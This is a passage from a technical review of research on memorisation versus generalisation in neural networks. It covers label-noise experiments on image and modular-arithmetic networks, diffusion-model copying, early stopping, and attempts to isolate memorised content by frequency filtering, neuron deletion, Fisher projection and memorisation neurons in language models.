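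The formulas are right, but group size does not explain the result, because $G_w$ also shrinks when there are fewer mislabelled examples. If their gradients are at right angles to one another, the squared length of $G_w$ is proportional to $n_w$, so dividing by $n_w$ gives the same push per example whatever the group size. The opposition from $G_c$ would be spread over fewer examples and slow each of them more. For $s_w$ to be larger, the gradients from the correct labels probably have to cancel one another.

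This could happen because two modular addition problems with the same first number, or the same second number, never have the same answer. At the start of training, a network treats such problems as similar because they share a number, so each step towards 12 as the answer to 5 + 7 also pushes 5 + 9 towards 12, which is wrong. A wrong label, however, can match the answer to a similar problem. If 5 + 7 is wrongly labelled 14, the correctly labelled problems 5 + 9 and 7 + 7 both push it towards 14. With fewer wrong labels, more of these similar problems are correctly labelled, which would also explain why the gap widened. Similar images, by contrast, usually share a label.

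Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST, with a three-layer network and full batches, where one epoch is a single step. The evidence for this is weak:

| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Expected on wrong labels without memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
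| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The last column assumes that the network has stored nothing about the wrong labels, so when it misses the true class of a digit, its answer matches a random wrong label one time in nine. The measured values are so close to the values in that column that they show no memorisation. At epoch 1 the network was simply worse than chance at recognising digits. The correction hardly matters for modular addition, where a random match has a probability below 1%.

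### Batch size, optimiser or task

Full batches alone do not reverse the order, since the planted-data experiment also used them. The optimiser alone does not reverse it either. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Adam, one of the optimisers in the arithmetic study, and those networks fitted the correct labels first.

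| Data | Batch | Optimiser | Labels the network fits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal and noise | full | gradient descent | correct |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 images | Adam | correct |
| MNIST | full | AdamW | correct, clearly so by epoch 2 |
| Modular addition | full | Adam, AdamW or Muon | wrong, by a small margin |

The MNIST network was trained with full batches and an Adam-type optimiser, and it still fitted the correct labels first once it began to learn. The task is therefore the most likely cause. Training on modular addition with small batches would help test this, because the cancellation between correct labels should persist, whereas under the proposed gradient explanation the reversal should fade.

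The arithmetic networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data long before they did well on new problems. This delay, called grokking, means that they initially memorised the correct labels as well as the wrong ones. Their early curves therefore compare two kinds of memorising, unlike the curves from the image experiments. The networks learned the rule only after both, which contradicts the predicted order more seriously than the small lead of the wrong labels does.

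### A second improvement late in training

Kubo and colleagues studied what happens after a network has fitted wrong labels. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers, for up to a million epochs. The seven-layer network fitted only the correct labels for about 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong ones, and its loss on test images rose. After about 7,000 epochs the test loss started to fall again, although the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The smaller networks did not show this pattern, which is called epoch-wise double descent.

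They averaged each layer's activations over the correctly labelled images of a class and over the mislabelled images of the same class, then measured the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. This similarity fell during training, most in the later layers. In the five- and seven-layer networks, it began to fall at about 1,000 epochs, when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. Test images that the network classified correctly had activations like those of the correctly labelled images, while the activations of misclassified test images were more like those of the mislabelled images.

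Kubo and colleagues propose that a small subnetwork learns the general patterns and that the rest of the network memorises the wrong labels. The average activations do not establish this. Some separation near the output is expected, because the network has to give different answers for a frog labelled "frog" and a frog labelled "ship". Images with different average activations can still pass through the same weights, and the researchers did not remove any neurons to see what the network would forget.

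The comparison between the networks also weakens the proposed link to double descent. The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one but showed no second fall in test loss. The three-layer network fitted the wrong labels equally well but separated the groups much less.

### Memorisation time grows with the dataset

Experiments on diffusion models can detect memorisation without wrong labels, because a model that has memorised its training images generates copies of them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

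A model with four million parameters needed about 100,000 steps to generate good faces, regardless of the number of training images. It began to copy training images later, after about 300 steps per image in the training set, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. The two times coincide at about 330 images. With more images, a model can generate good new faces for a period before it starts copying, and that period lengthens as the dataset grows.

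Copying starts later on larger datasets, but not simply because the model sees each image less often. With 512 images per batch, copying starts after 300 steps per training image, by which point the model has seen each image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. With full batches, the model sees every image at every step, yet the time until copying still grew in proportion to the number of images, so the number of repetitions needed grew too.

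The two-patch model predicts this, since the time it takes to memorise noise is proportional to the number of examples $n$, while the time it takes to learn the signal does not depend on $n$. Arpit and colleagues had seen a related effect in classifiers. Larger training sets took longer to fit completely, and the increase was much greater when some of the images were pure noise.

Bonnaire and colleagues derive the two times in a simple network with $p$ random features and a trained output layer. Training proceeds independently along certain directions in the space of output weights, at a speed set by each direction's eigenvalue. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups. The first group has about as many eigenvalues as there are input dimensions. These are large and do not depend on $n$, and training along their directions improves the model on new data.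 The second group has about $n$ eigenvalues, which are smaller and proportional to $p/n$, and training along their directions fits the individual examples.

Two other studies find the same growth. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), image diffusion models began copying their training images after a training time roughly proportional to the number of those images. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images with the largest training set and 100% with the smaller ones. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same proportionality and concludes that large models rarely memorise in practice because doing so would take an unreasonable amount of training.

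That study also found that larger models memorise sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same, but in their experiments doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to generate good faces and the time it took to start copying training images. A wider network therefore needed about the same number of images to avoid copying as a narrower one, at least between one and 16 million parameters.

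These experiments separate generalising from memorising without relying on wrong labels. However, a diffusion model, unlike a classifier, has to reproduce whole images, and copying a face means storing the face's shared features as well as its input noise.

### When stopping early helps

If a network learns the signal first, stopping training before it memorises seems sensible. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, worked out when this is true in the rules-and-facts model, where a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The answer depends on the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ between the linear part of the kernel, which learns the rule, and the non-linear part, which stores the random labels. Stopping early lowers the error on new inputs only if

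$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

With 10% random labels the threshold is 1.03, the same value at which Farné and colleagues found that a kernel can store every fact without learning the rule any less well. Above the threshold, the non-linear part penalises the linear part too weakly, and stopping early partly makes up for this. At or below it, the error keeps falling until the model has fitted every random label. The kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to the end, has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

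The threshold does not depend on the number of examples or on the starting weights, though both affect how much stopping early helps. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, stopping early starts to help when more than 26% of the labels are random. Over much of the range that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted, stopping early lowers the error by less than half a percentage point. An explicit penalty on large weights does slightly better, because stopping early never quite reaches the lowest possible error.

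They also trained neural networks on images of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled cars. In shallow networks and networks with fixed random features, the error on new cats and dogs rose as the network fitted the car labels. In larger, deeper convolutional networks, the error was lowest after the network had fitted all the car labels, so stopping early brought almost no benefit. This held with different batch sizes and optimisers, including Adam.

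Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the test with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs, where such labels can contradict the rule. About half of these labels were correct by chance, so roughly 10% of all the training labels were wrong. The deeper networks with at least about ten parameters per training image again performed best after fitting all the random labels, although in some designs the error rose visibly afterwards.

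Montanari and Urbani's analysis and the theorem on wrong labels both predict that fitting wrong labels eventually does harm. Both concern two-layer networks, and the shallow networks here behaved as they predict. So did the fully connected networks trained on MNIST with wrong labels, whose test accuracy fell late in training. Depth and convolutional layers seem to limit the harm, but the kernel theory does not explain how.

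### Two speeds in one set of weights

A fixed-feature model can learn a rule and memorise random labels in either order. In simulations of the rules-and-facts model, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the kernel, the starting weights and the number of examples per dimension. With large starting weights, the model memorised the random labels before it had finished learning the rule. With other settings, its error on new inputs was lowest while it still got many of the random labels wrong. The order in which a model fits its data is therefore a poor guide to whether it learns features.

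Two separate times suggest two processes, especially when only one of the times grows with the size of the dataset. They do not show that the processes use different weights, because training curves would look much the same whether the processes shared weights or used separate neurons. In the random-feature model of Bonnaire and colleagues, the fast and slow directions are combinations of the same output weights, so a typical weight takes part in both generalising and memorising. Similarly, in the two-patch model, a single filter can contain both the signal vector and the noise of many training examples.

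Telling these cases apart requires an intervention, such as deleting part of a trained network and checking whether it no longer reproduces the wrong labels from training but still classifies new examples correctly. Liu and Lu tried this on their arithmetic networks.

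## Attempts to split trained image and arithmetic networks

If an operation on a trained network's weights removes only what the network has memorised, the network should classify a photograph of a frog labelled "ship" as a frog again. Its accuracy on the wrong labels should fall to nearly zero, while its test accuracy stays the same or rises. How much the experimenter has to know beforehand also matters, because real datasets don't come with a list of their wrong labels.

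### Filtering an arithmetic network by frequency

The clearest success comes from the two-layer networks that Liu and Lu trained on addition modulo 113 (where 60 + 70 is 17) in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, because researchers know how such networks represent the rule. Liu and Lu used half of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for training, gave up to 80% of the training pairs a wrong answer, and trained for 200,000 epochs. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the training sums are correct.

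Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights. The list $u$ gives its response to each possible first number, $v$ its response to each second number, and $w$ its effect on the score of each possible answer. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, the neuron adds $w_k\,\phi(u_a+v_b)$ to the score of answer $k$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. If $\phi$ squares its input, there is a known exact solution in which all three lists are waves of the same frequency $\omega$:

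$$u_a = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\alpha\Big),\quad v_b = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\beta\Big),\quad w_k = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega k}{113}+\alpha+\beta\Big).$$

Multiplying out $w_k(u_a+v_b)^2$ gives several terms, one of which is $\tfrac12\cos\big(2\pi\omega(a+b-k)/113\big)$. This term does not contain the phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it adds up across neurons, while the other terms have phases that differ between neurons and cancel. The remaining term is largest when $k$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, the correct answer.

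There is no known exact solution for the ordinary ReLU, but trained ReLU networks develop similar waves. Liu and Lu therefore filtered each neuron in three steps:

1. Find the strongest frequency in $w$.
2. Keep only that frequency in $u$, $v$ and $w$.
3. Build one network from the parts kept and another, the residual network, from everything else.

A list of 113 numbers consists of a constant and 56 frequencies with two numbers each, and the filter keeps only one frequency, or two numbers out of 113. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, while the unfiltered network did poorly. The residual network reproduced most of the wrong labels but performed badly on new sums.

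This strict filter would not produce the rule from arbitrary weights, because the phases also have to match. In an untrained network, the three waves of a neuron have unrelated phases, so the useful terms would cancel along with the others. In the trained networks, the phase of $w$ was close to the sum of the other two phases, as in the exact solution, though the match was worse with more wrong labels. The trained weights therefore contained the rule before filtering, but the memorised labels obscured it in the output.

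A second check changed the activation function after training. The output of a ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. A reversed ReLU, which responds only to negative inputs, has the same absolute-value part but the opposite linear part. Replacing the ReLU with the reversed version preserved or raised test accuracy and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels. The rule thus seems to depend mainly on the absolute-value part of the neurons' responses, while the memorised labels also depend on the linear part.

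The filter also improved networks trained without any wrong labels. These networks at first memorise even the correct sums, so the filter may be removing what remains of this memorisation.

The split is not exact, however. The activation function acts on the sum of the two parts, so the outputs of the filtered and residual networks do not add up to the output of the original. For example, a ReLU turns 3 − 2 into 1, but it turns 3 and −2 separately into 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

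### Dividing the neurons

A simpler way to split a network is to keep some neurons and delete the rest. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, had already tried this on modular addition. They scored each neuron by its inverse participation ratio (IPR), which for the list $w$ with Fourier coefficients $\tilde w_k$ is

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde w_k|^4}{\big(\sum_k |\tilde w_k|^2\big)^2}.$$

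The IPR is high if one frequency dominates and low if the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. Doshi and colleagues averaged it over a neuron's three lists.

Doshi and colleagues used the squared activation and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. The networks fitted these labels and were also close to 100% accurate on new sums. Their neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Deleting neurons from the lowest IPR upwards reduced accuracy on the random labels but left test accuracy high, while deleting from the highest IPR downwards had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded that the network uses distinct subnetworks for the rule and for the memorised labels.

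They also found that common training techniques can make this separation. With enough weight decay or dropout, the low-IPR neurons almost disappeared, and the networks gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums. Training with batch normalisation left these neurons in place but scaled down their outputs.

Liu and Lu reached a different conclusion with ReLU networks and more wrong labels. Besides IPR, they used a score they call strength, the largest output a neuron could contribute, which does not require knowing about frequencies. They ranked the neurons by score and kept the group of highest-scoring neurons that was most accurate on correctly labelled validation sums. They also looked for the smallest group of lowest-scoring neurons that could still reproduce the wrong labels. In wide networks, the two groups did not overlap.

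However, keeping only the top group raised test accuracy far less than filtering did. Filtering the top group as well raised accuracy further, but it remained well below that of the filtered whole network. The deleted neurons must therefore have contained a substantial part of the rule.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The networks of Doshi and colleagues were almost perfect on new sums before any neurons were deleted, so the deletions only had to preserve that accuracy. In Liu and Lu's noisiest settings, the deletions had to recover a rule that no longer showed in the output. This is a harder test, and neurons that are specialised enough to pass the first can still mix the two functions too much to pass it.

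The frequency filter works better than deleting neurons because it can remove part of a neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron's list $w$ is a wave of height 3 plus irregular values of about 1 that help to store wrong labels. The filter keeps the wave and removes the irregular values, whereas deleting the neuron removes both. Learning and memorising can therefore be separated by frequency but not by neuron. Similarly, in the two-patch model, anyone who knows the signal vector $\mu$ can remove the noise from every filter, but deleting whole filters would also delete signal.

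For addition, the frequencies correspond to $\mu$, and researchers knew about them in advance. Multiplication shows why this knowledge matters. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. A network could therefore multiply by using waves in the exponents, but those waves would look irregular with the numbers in their usual order. Deleting neurons by IPR did not noticeably improve performance on multiplication, although deleting them by strength did. For photographs, nobody knows the corresponding coordinates.

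Knowing the right coordinates may not be enough in deeper networks either. Liu and Lu trained a transformer on addition with wrong labels and then kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the network still reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels. Filtering the other layers might reduce that share further.

### Layers and channels in image classifiers

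In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested whether image classifiers memorise in their last few layers, as many researchers had assumed. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, reset one layer to its initial weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the retrained network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The frozen layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

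Maini and colleagues found the same for atypical images with correct labels. Whichever layer they retrained on typical images alone, the network again classified all the atypical ones correctly. So the memorised examples are not stored in any single layer.

They then looked for the individual channels behind each image's prediction. For one image at a time, they repeatedly switched off the channel that mattered most to that image's prediction and least to other images, until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Switching off the channels for a mislabelled image also harmed predictions on the rest of the training set less.

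Maini and colleagues conclude that a few channels, scattered over many layers, store each memorised example. But wrong labels might be easier to disrupt, because they have smaller margins in the two-patch model. If the noise contributes 3 and the signal 2, the margin is 5 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A small disturbance would then reverse the wrong label even if every filter stored an equal part of it.

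The gradients also suggest that mislabelled and correctly labelled images compete for the same weights. Their average gradients had a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time that the network was memorising the wrong labels. Mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data, but their total gradient was about as large as that of all the other images. The two-patch model predicts that the two groups will push the signal coefficient in opposite directions.

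### Dividing the network before training

Maini and colleagues next built the division into training, using a method called example-tied dropout. Some channels in every layer are always on. Each training image also has a small set of extra channels that are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra channels. The table shows accuracy before and after this step for datasets that each have 10% wrong labels.

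| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Correct training labels | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a network with 82.7% test accuracy that had memorised nothing would match about 1.9% of the wrong labels by chance, so a match rate of 3.1% suggests that almost all memorisation was removed. A network with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels, so using fewer channels does not explain the result.

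This experiment produced the best separation of any of the image experiments. However, the researchers chose which channels would memorise before training began, so the result shows that a network can keep the two functions apart, but not that ordinary training does so.

The correctly labelled images matter more for Allen-Zhu and Li's account. About 9% of those in CIFAR-10 depended on the extra channels, and most of these were unusual or ambiguous, or had wrong labels in the original dataset. The account predicts that the shared features will not cover some images like these. But the extra channels could just as easily have stored a rare feature of these images as their speckle. The always-on channels also memorised to some extent, since they correctly classified 90.8% of the training images with correct labels but only 82.7% of the test images.

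### Directions in the weights that few images use

Another approach is to look for combinations of weights that matter to many images, and remove the rest. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, did this with a ResNet-20, adapting a method from work on language models. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to changes in its weights $\theta$. For $N$ images $x_i$ and class probabilities $p(c\mid x_i)$, it is

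$$F = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_c p(c\mid x_i)\,s_{ic}\,s_{ic}^\top, \qquad s_{ic} = \nabla_\theta \log p(c\mid x_i).$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $F$ are directions in the space of weights, ordered from the most to the least sensitive. The Fisher projection replaces a layer's weights with

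$$\theta_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_j^\top\theta)\,u_j,$$

which keeps only the parts of the weights that lie along the top $k$ directions.

The method relies on $F$ being an average over images. With 50,500 images, a direction that affects the prediction for only one image has an eigenvalue 50,500 times smaller than a direction that affects the prediction for every image just as strongly. Shared features should therefore be near the top of the order, and details of single images near the bottom.

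Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random Gaussian pixels, each with a random label, to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained the network until it fitted everything, then projected the weights of one layer at a time onto a limited number of directions. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both the training and test photographs. This layer has 432 weights in the standard ResNet-20 design, so 45 directions are about a tenth of the total. The same projection cut accuracy on the Gaussian images from 100% to about 30%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network retained the labels of roughly a fifth of them.

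In the last layer, the projection could not separate the photographs from the Gaussian images. Accuracy on training photographs, test photographs and Gaussian images rose together as the number of directions increased. By that layer, the network probably represents a Gaussian image labelled "cat" much as it represents a photograph of a cat.

### How close this comes to input noise

The Gaussian images contain no shared features, so the network can fit them only through input noise. The experiment is therefore the closest test so far of noise memorisation as the theorems define it. It shows that some of the weights that fit input noise lie along different directions from the weights that classify photographs.

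This setup still differs considerably from Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which the noise is part of an ordinary photograph with a correct label and a feature that the network has not learned. The Gaussian images are pure noise with random labels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but unrelated in a Gaussian image, so the first layer may use different filters for the two. Photographs make up 99% of the data behind $F$, so the projection may simply discard filters that respond to abrupt changes between pixels. The later layers could then still store the memorised labels but no longer receive the input that triggers them.

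A closer test would add random pixels to a corner of correctly labelled photographs that the network otherwise misclassifies. If the network learned to classify these photographs by the added pixels, a successful projection would make it misclassify them again without changing how it classifies other photographs.

Bernstein and colleagues also tried to remove single images. They computed the Fisher matrix for one image and deleted its top directions from the weights. Deleting nine directions for one Gaussian image reduced accuracy on the whole Gaussian set from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on test photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The network therefore stored the Gaussian images partly along shared directions. In the theorems, however, the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so removing one would hardly affect the others.

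Memorised wrong labels were easier to remove one photograph at a time. After nine directions were deleted for a mislabelled photograph, the network assigned that photograph its true class more often than its wrong label, while accuracy on the wrong labels across the mislabelled set stayed at 99.8%. But each removal reduced test accuracy by about one percentage point, so the method could not remove thousands of wrong labels.

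### Fisher projection with wrong labels

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the projection on a network trained with 10% wrong labels. In the first layer, the top directions again favoured what the network had learned over what it had memorised. The network then assigned many mislabelled photographs to their true class, although the projection did not remove all of the memorisation.

In the last convolutional layers, the projection partly restored the true classes when the researchers computed $F$ from correctly labelled images only. The separation was much weaker when they used a sample of the whole training set, and it disappeared when they projected all layers together. The method therefore works best when researchers already know which labels are wrong, just as the frequency filter works when they know the rule.

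The proposed explanation also fits mislabelled photographs less well. For each direction in the first layer, the researchers measured how much each image contributes to its eigenvalue. As expected, photographs dominated the top directions and Gaussian images dominated the bottom ones. But mislabelled photographs contributed the same share to the top and bottom directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each memorised example has its own directions, and it may explain why the removal was incomplete.

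To show why removing directions can help at all, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model. Its inputs have $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, random numbers that identify an example but are unrelated to its label. When the model fits $n$ noisy labels, it gives the barcode features some weight because they happen to correlate with the errors. Deleting those weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new data by

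$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, this is about 11% of $\sigma^2$. The formula requires more examples than features, so it describes a model that can't memorise all its labels.

In the linear model, projection can also remove useful information along with noise. This happens when an informative feature varies too little, because its direction then mixes with those of the barcode features. In the example, the feature's variance must be less than about 1.3 times that of a barcode feature for this to happen. When few labels are wrong, keeping every direction is best. Projection could also hurt performance on the rare images studied by Feldman and Zhang. A feature that only a handful of photographs share has almost as little weight in the average as speckle does, so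 a Fisher projection would probably remove both.

Removing memorised content clearly improved performance in one case. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on a fixed set of regression tasks, each presented as a series of numerical examples. The network first did well on new tasks, then got worse at them as it memorised the training tasks. Projecting the feed-forward layer in the second of its three blocks recovered about half of the performance the network had lost on new tasks. Projecting any other layer made the network worse on both new and memorised tasks.

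### A trace of memorisation in the gradients

Even when researchers cannot remove memorised examples, they may be able to detect them. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed the gradient of the last layer for each training example and measured how many directions these gradients cover. If $p_k$ is the share of their total variance along the $k$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

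$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Gradients spread equally over ten directions have an effective rank of 10.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, the effective rank rose while the network was memorising and fell once it had fitted the wrong labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the peak grew with the share of wrong labels:

| Wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
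|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 28.9 | 62.7 | 79.0 | 97.1 |

The likely reason is that the gradients of mislabelled images point in many different directions, which spreads out the variance.

Bathula and Joshi then left out one example at a time to see how much each added to the peak. With half of the labels wrong, mislabelled images made up 95% of the 100 largest contributors for the ResNet-18, but only 69% for a vision transformer. When the wrong labels were mistakes by human annotators, mislabelled images made up 94% of the top 100, compared with 40% of the images examined. The measure is much less reliable beyond the top of the ranking. On the human mistakes, a randomly chosen mislabelled image contributed more than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only about 61% of the time.

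The effect might have come from difficult images in general, so Bathula and Joshi also looked at correctly labelled images with a high loss. These added almost nothing to the effective rank, while mislabelled images that the network had already fitted added a lot. However, the two groups differed in more than their labels, because a high loss means that the network had not yet fitted the difficult images. A fairer comparison would use difficult, correctly labelled images that the network had just fitted. Without it, the study shows that memorising wrong labels leaves a trace, but it doesn't show whether memorising a correctly labelled image of a rare car leaves a similar one.

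This trace appears in the last layer, where the Fisher projection could not separate anything. The two results are compatible because gradients can differ during training even if their effects cannot be separated in the final weights.

### What the hidden layers still contain

The arithmetic networks contained a rule that was not apparent from their output. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for something similar in image classifiers without changing their weights. They recorded the activations of a hidden layer and found the main directions of variation for each class. Their probe assigned a new image to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with the image's activations. They built the probe once from the noisy training labels and once from the true ones.

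The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the layer where the probe did best.

| Wrong labels | Network's own output | Probe, noisy labels | Probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| 36% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| 54% | 34.5% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| 72% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |

The gains from noisy labels are less surprising than they look, because any method that pools all the images with the same label will average out much of the noise. With 72% of the labels wrong, 28% of the images labelled "frog" are still frogs, while each of the other nine classes makes up only 8%. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that several standard probes did about as well as theirs. More tellingly, their probe often beat the trained network's output even when applied to an untrained network with random weights.

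The probe usually did better on at least one layer of the trained network than on the untrained network. One exception was an MNIST network trained with 72% wrong labels. The probe raised its accuracy from 32% to 83%, one of the largest gains in the study, but this is not evidence that training produced useful features, because the probe did at least as well on the untrained network.

The probes built from true labels are stronger evidence, because they did better in trained than in untrained networks for every model tested. In the ResNet-18, their accuracy fell by less than four percentage points as the share of wrong labels rose from 18% to 72%. This counts against the strong feature unlearning that Montanari and Urbani predicted for two-layer networks. Probe accuracy fell much further in an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, from 39.5% to 15.0% as the share of wrong labels rose from about 20%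 to 79%. But that network may never have learned good features from so few correct labels.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried to use the hidden information to repair the networks. They relabelled the training set with the probe's predictions and trained the same network for up to 30 more epochs. For a convolutional network on MNIST with 36% wrong labels, the new labels contained 89% fewer errors, and test accuracy improved. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with the same share of wrong labels, the new labels contained only 2% fewer errors, and test accuracy hardly changed. The method still needed some correct labels, because the researchers chose which layer to probe by measuring the probe's accuracy on a fifth of the test images.

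## Attempts to split language models

In a language model, memorisation usually means reproducing a training passage word for word, or repeating the wrong answer to a mislabelled training problem. The training text contains no planted noise vector whose growth researchers could track in the weights. Passages differ mostly in the order of common words, so stored detail is harder to tell from shared knowledge than in the two-patch model.

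### Memorisation measured in bits

Reproducing a text does not prove that a model has memorised it. A model that gives the correct value of $2^{100}$ may have seen the answer or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that approximates the general distribution of text. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is

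$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) = H(x\mid\theta) - H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $x$, given the models after the bar. Generalisation is everything else the trained model contains about $x$.

Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, but a model that assigns $x$ a probability $p$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the reference model compresses a passage to 200 bits and the trained model compresses it to 140, the trained model has memorised 60 bits, whereas a trained model that used 220 bits would have memorised none. Unlike the information budget for label noise, this measure can detect memorisation of correct training data.

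Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens (normally words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

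The figure varies between transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and finds 0.78 bits per parameter for its own small transformers. Both figures are amounts reached in training, so the true capacity could be higher.

On web text without duplicates, models memorised more as the dataset grew, until its size reached their capacity. Beyond that point they memorised less, and their loss on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples. With the largest datasets, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalisation explained the training passages they could still complete.

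The division depends on the reference model. A rare fact counts as generalisation if the reference model has learned it from its larger dataset, and as memorisation otherwise. The measure gives only the amount of memorisation, so it can't show whether a model stores memorised text in separate weights.

### Why separate neurons were not enough

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) looked for such a separation in a transformer with 344 million parameters. They trained it on 20,000 simple children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories came with strings of random tokens. They then used two existing methods to find and delete the neurons most responsible for the repeated text.

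Integrated gradients worked well for removing the random strings but less well for the ordinary stories. Pruning generally did more damage to the model. With both methods, removing ordinary stories harmed the model more than removing random strings. The random strings are closer to the input noise in the theorems, while an ordinary story shares its vocabulary and grammar with the other stories.

A theorem about two-layer linear networks suggests why training might mix the two functions. Suppose memorising a passage requires a change of size 2 in the network's output. Storing this change along one new direction, separate from everything else, adds 4 to the squared size of the weights. Spreading it over that direction and three existing ones, in parts of 0.5, adds at most 1.5 under the theorem's assumptions. Gradient descent from a suitable start finds the smallest weights that fit the data,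 so it does not reach the separate solution. However, the proof assumes that the spread-out solution also fits all the data, and it does not show how thoroughly a real network mixes the two functions.

Ghosal and colleagues next tried to force a separation during training. They divided each feed-forward layer into memorisation neurons, which only repeated stories could change, and general neurons, which only the other stories could change. Even with all its neurons in place, this model had a clearly higher validation loss than an ordinary one. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which also contain useful examples of language.

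Deleting the memorisation neurons raised the validation loss further, and this increase grew as training went on. Although the two groups received separate updates, both contributed to every prediction, so the general neurons learned to depend on the memorisation neurons' output, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. For example, if the memorisation neurons add 0.3 to an output whose target is 1, the general neurons learn to add the other 0.7, and deleting the memorisation neurons leaves an error of 0.3.

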